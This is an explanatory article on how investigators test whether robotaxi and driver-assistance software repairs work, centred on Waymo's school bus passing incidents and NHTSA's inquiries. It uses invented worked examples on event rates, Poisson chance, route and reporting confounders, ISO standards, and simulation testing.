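Engineers can also look for the cause inside the network. They run it on two versions of a scene, one where the car brakes and one where it doesn't, then copy some of the internal numbers from the successful run into the failed one. If copying one layer's numbers makes the car brake, that layer carries the information that was missing. Researchers use this technique, called activation patching, to study language models. It comes close to a true replacement test, but it only locates a group of numbers, and engineers still have to work out what they represent.

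Simulators that generate video remove the main limit of replay, because the images change when the car brakes. But they also add a new source of error. If the simulator draws the person more clearly than the real camera did, the failure will disappear for a reason unrelated to the repair.

Supporters of end-to-end driving can reply that the object list also causes failures. If the list has no entry for an officer's hand signal, the system cannot pass the signal to its planner, while an end-to-end network has no such gap between its parts. Engineers can also retrain the network on the failed scene without knowing which part was at fault, and this may well fix the failure in that scene. But if they don't know whether the network failed to recognise a dark coat, a kneeling person or a broken bicycle, they don't know which other scenes to test.

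## Finding a pattern across a fleet and testing the repair

Replacing one stage's output can show why one car failed on one day, but not how often the fleet fails in the same way or whether a repair has worked. For that, an investigator needs a rate, which is the number of events divided by the number of chances for one to happen. The investigator defines the event, searches the fleet's recordings for it, counts the encounters in which it could have happened, and compares the rate between software versions.

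The federal school bus investigation began with a single event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and set out to find similar cases.

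### Defining and finding the events

Counts of "school bus incidents" differ by date and by what they include. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November. The district's count was 20 by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*, and 23 when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo's recall report covers only the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault in its August release.

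Even if all 12 came from Austin, they would leave out at least eight of the district's 20 incidents. To test a repair, an investigator should therefore count every event with the same behaviour, such as "the car moved past a bus whose stop arm was out", and sort the events by cause afterwards, because counting only those that fit the company's diagnosis assumes the diagnosis is right.

The search can also go wrong, especially if it relies on the detector under investigation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 50 school buses in a term (all figures are invented). In 40 cases the detector reported the stop arm but the planner didn't stop the car. In the other 10 the detector missed the arm. An engineer searches the stored object lists for moments when the car was moving and a stop arm was out. The search returns only the 40 cases. The company repairs the planner, repeats the search next term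 and finds nothing. The repair looks perfect, but the fleet is still passing buses whose stop arms it doesn't detect.

Engineers can avoid this problem by searching with something that doesn't depend on that detector. They can run a larger model over the stored images, though a model trained on the same labels may miss the same objects. They can also check recordings from the places and times at which buses stop, or compare the company's list with video from the buses.

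Two separate searches also make it possible to estimate how many events both of them missed. If one search finds a events, the other finds b, and c events appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ a × b / c

In the invented example, the company's search found 40 events. If bus cameras found 25, of which 20 were also on the company's list, the estimated total is 40 × 25 / 20 = 50. The company's search found 80% of the events that the cameras recorded, so it probably found about 80% of all events. This works only if the two searches miss events independently. If low sun hides the stop arm from the car and also spoils the bus's video, both searches will miss the same events and the estimate will be too low.

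When NHTSA investigated FSD's late warnings in poor visibility, Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's internal data and labelling had prevented "a uniform identification and analysis" of crashes with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it was studying. The agency identified seven of the nine crashes it counted through mandatory crash reports or the media.

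The true number may therefore be higher than nine, but NHTSA has published nothing that shows by how much. The gaps also make it harder to judge Tesla's updates. If the company labelled crashes more thoroughly than it had the year before, the count could rise even though the software had improved.

Differences between places can mislead in the same way. By 5 December 2025, Atlanta's schools knew of six cases and Austin's knew of 20. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses carry automatic enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on someone seeing the car. The cars may have behaved just as badly in Atlanta as in Austin.

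### Counting the encounters

The number of events in a fleet means little unless we also know how many chances there were for them to happen. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 in 2026 by early October. Waymo put many more cars on the road over that time, so these figures don't show whether a given car became more likely to crash. In 82 of the 186 crashes, the Waymo car was standing still.

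Failure rates are usually calculated per mile, but this works badly for some failures. A fleet could drive millions of miles in July, when schools are out, without meeting a school bus picking up or dropping off children, and its rate of illegal passes per mile would be zero. It is better to divide the number of illegal passes by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus with its signals on.

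NHTSA made a similar request in its separate investigation of the crash in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, asking how many times each vehicle had crossed a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

Investigators should also record the software version for every encounter and calculate a separate rate for each version, because a new release can introduce a fault. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release that caused the school bus fault. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict it. Waymo's account of the release supports him on this fault.

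### Was the drop more than luck?

Suppose a fleet would have 12 events in the next term if nobody repaired anything (an invented figure). It won't have exactly 12, because events come at random. If they are independent, the chance of k or fewer events when the average is λ follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k or fewer) = Σᵢ e^(−λ) · λⁱ / i!, for i from 0 to k

The table compares a repair that does nothing, which leaves the average at 12, with one that halves the rate to 6.

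| Events after the repair | Chance if the repair did nothing | Chance if it halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 35% | 96% |
| 8 or fewer | 16% | 85% |
| 5 or fewer | 2% | 45% |
| 2 or fewer | 0.05% | 6% |

A useless repair would still be followed by a drop from 12 to 8 or fewer about one time in six, so a one-third drop is weak evidence that a repair works. A drop to five or fewer is much better evidence. But a company that insists on five or fewer will, more than half the time, reject a repair that halves the rate, because the numbers are small.

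More encounters solve this problem. With four times as many, the expected number of events would be 48 without a repair and 24 with one that halves the rate. If the repair had no effect, there would be 24 or fewer events only about once in 10,000 tests.

The 2% also assumes that the average of 12 is known exactly, but it comes from counting events in an earlier period, and that count is partly luck too. A fleet might have 12 events before the repair and 5 in the same number of encounters afterwards. If the repair did nothing, each of the 17 events was equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance that 5 or fewer would fall in the second is about 7%.

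A clean record also leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. The formula used earlier for ladders, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 independent encounters with no illegal passes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a day (another invented figure), a rate at that limit would mean about two illegal passes a day. And if the 3,000 encounters were with the same 30 buses at the same stops every morning, they are much weaker evidence about a bus on an unfamiliar street.

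### Changed routes, seasons and reporting

A drop can be too large to be explained by chance and still not be caused by the repair. In the following invented example, the software is the same in both periods. It passes 1% of the stopped buses it meets on narrow streets and 0.1% of those it meets on wide roads.

| | Encounters on narrow streets | Encounters on wide roads | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
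| Before | 1,000 | 2,000 | 12 |
| After | 200 | 2,800 | 4.8 |

The company has merely sent its cars down fewer narrow streets. The total number of encounters hasn't changed, so even a rate per encounter would show a 60% improvement. A comparison limited to narrow streets would show no improvement.

Companies often change routes while they work on a repair. After the construction-zone incidents of spring 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving. According to NHTSA, it began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. A lack of incidents in early June would have shown only that few cars were on freeways. The test of the software began on 25 June, and the first of the closed-lane incidents that led to Waymo's next recall came more than three months later, on 1 October.

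The Austin school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, with no driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am or from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused. If Waymo had agreed, the incidents would probably have almost stopped. That would have protected the children but made it impossible to judge the repair.

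What the cars encounter also changes with the season. School buses don't run during school holidays, and in winter more children board before sunrise, when lamps are easier to see but people are harder. Comparing one November with another is therefore safer than comparing November with July, provided the fleet still drives in the same places.

Changes in reporting can hide a real improvement or create a false one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that observers report half of all events before a repair and 80% afterwards, because the news has made people watch for them. If the true number falls from 12 to 8, the reported number rises from 6 to about 6.4. An investigator can reduce the problem by using only sources that recorded in the same way throughout, such as a fixed set of bus cameras.

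Engineers also tend to start a repair after an unusually bad month. Suppose a company tracks 50 kinds of event, each averaging 12 a month. In a typical month, about two of the 50 will reach 19 or more by chance. If engineers try to fix those two and the repair does nothing, their counts will still drop to about 12 on average the next month. The month that prompted the repair should therefore not serve as the baseline for judging it.

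The cleanest way for a company to test a repair is to give the new release to a random half of its cars and compare the two halves on the same roads and days, so that routes, seasons and reporting affect both equally. But this leaves a known fault in the other half. Waymo's staged rollout in November 2025 allowed a short comparison of this kind. However, the 12 citations came over 51 days, and at that rate the whole fleet would have received fewer than three during the rollout, far too few to compare.

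### Did Waymo's school bus repair work?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT in December 2025 that the updates finished by 17 November had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither claim came with the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers had encountered, and nobody else can check either claim without those numbers.

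The incidents continued. The Austin district told CBS News that a 20th citation came after Waymo announced it had fixed the problem. The 12 January case, in which a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, also came after the update. According to the NTSB, another incident two days later involved a bus on a special-needs route.

The district's figures allow a rough test of the repair's early months. The district counted 20 incidents in about 16 weeks of term up to 5 December, and three more in roughly five weeks of term up to 23 January. At the autumn rate, about six incidents would be expected in those five weeks. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer, so the figures are consistent with either a partial improvement or no improvement. The comparison is also imperfect because the autumn count includes a few weeks after the repair.

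On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the filing by the small news site Bot Mutiny, says that NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The agency closed its earlier evaluation and will use the query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

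In a query, NHTSA asks questions about the repair. This can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The public version of the query lacks the figures that an outsider would need. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and listed only eight citations from the Austin district.

Without the totals, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in most of the fleet for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the repair. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 25 in the ten months after it (invented figures). Most incidents would have come after the repair, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by 75%. The majority does show that the cars kept passing stopped buses after the repair, so a parent or a police officer would say the problem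 was not over.

The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026". Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and wants to talk further about how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

Bot Mutiny could not verify the claim about citations, but if it is complete, it is fairly strong evidence that something improved. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of term between the end of March and early November. At the autumn 2025 rate, the district would have recorded about 25 incidents in that time, and a fall to zero would almost never happen by chance. This assumes that the bus cameras and the police worked as before, and that Waymo's cars met as many buses.

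Even so, a clean record from March would not show that the November repair worked, because Waymo may have changed the software, the routes or its instructions to remote staff in the four months between. Engineers can check the log of every later incident for the fault that Waymo named, a decision to drive on rather than block a priority vehicle. If the fault appears in any of them, the repair was incomplete; otherwise, the repair removed it and the later incidents had other causes. NHTSA can ask for those logs, but the public can't see them.

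### What the safety standards ask for

Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company that says a problem is fixed, after what he counts as two failed fixes. A company can build some of that trust by deciding what will count as success before it looks at the results, and some car industry standards include this step.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains what each standard covers. ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and faulty software. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a sensor that can't detect an obstacle in a certain light. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI. The researchers work at Qualcomm, which sells chips for driver-assistance systems.

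Under ISO 21448, a developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. The criterion might require that the system be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that its benefits outweigh any new dangers. The developer then turns the criterion into validation targets for particular kinds of scene, each with a required level of statistical confidence.

The researchers' example of a target is no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without an event to show with 95% confidence that it had met this target. If one event occurred, it would need about 4.7 million. A fleet as large as Waymo's drives 3 million kilometres in a few days, but its cars rarely encounter a stopped school bus, so a target for school buses would have to be set per encounter. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000,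 the company would need 300,000 encounters without an event.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should link every safety requirement for the AI to a requirement for the dataset, and every dataset requirement back to a safety requirement. For example, the requirement to detect a school bus's extended stop arm at dawn should lead to a set of labelled dawn images, and anyone who finds those images missing should be able to tell which requirement is in doubt. Developers should also test the model alone and the whole system, monitor the AI after release, and obtain fresh approval whenever it changes. Fresh approval matters most for a fleet whose software changes every few weeks.

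Abbaspour and colleagues also warn about a gap in safety work at Level 2. Under ISO 26262, a component gets a low rating if a failure is unlikely, mild or easy for the driver to control, and developers may then exempt it from strict safety work. In the paper's example, a car on an ordinary road wrongly locates itself on a nearby motorway and offers hands-off driving. The component has the lowest rating because the driver is responsible, but the driver may not know that the offer is a mistake. The researchers argue that such a component still needs a full assessment under ISO 21448.

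These standards describe a sound process, but the developer chooses the criterion and collects the evidence, so it could follow every step with a weak target. A claim of compliance is therefore useful to an outsider only if the developer also publishes the target, the number of encounters and the number of failures.

### What simulation and old test cases can show

Before releasing a repair, a company tests the new software on recorded failures and simulated scenes. In its recall report, Waymo says it released the school bus update after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. Its cars kept passing school buses after the update, so the tests either didn't cover those situations or didn't match real road conditions closely enough.

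Old test cases are good at showing that a known failure has not come back, but poor at estimating how often new failures will occur, especially if engineers have adjusted the software until every case passes. A better method is to hold some cases back. Suppose a company has 60 recorded school bus failures, uses 40 to develop the repair and keeps 20 that the engineers never see, so they cannot tune the software to pass them. If the new release passes all 20, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such scenes is still 14%.

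The company should also run the old, faulty release through the same tests. If it passes, the tests can't detect the fault, and a pass by the new release doesn't show that the repair worked.

Simulation can produce thousands of variations on one scene, with different light, traffic and timing, without putting a child near a moving car. It is well suited to finding failures. It is much weaker evidence that they are rare, because all the scenes share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator draws every stop arm clean, upright and fully extended, 100,000 successful runs don't test whether the car recognizes a dirty or half-open one. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 for the failure rate, but only in the simulated world.

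Engineers can check the simulator by recreating recorded encounters in it and comparing the results. If the car fails in 5 of 100 recorded encounters but in none of the simulated copies, the simulator is too easy. Engineers also need to simulate the people involved, including their mistakes. A test in which the remote agent always answers correctly could not have revealed what happened in Austin on 12 January. A better test would sometimes give the car the wrong answer while the bus's lights were still flashing, and check whether the car stayed where it was.
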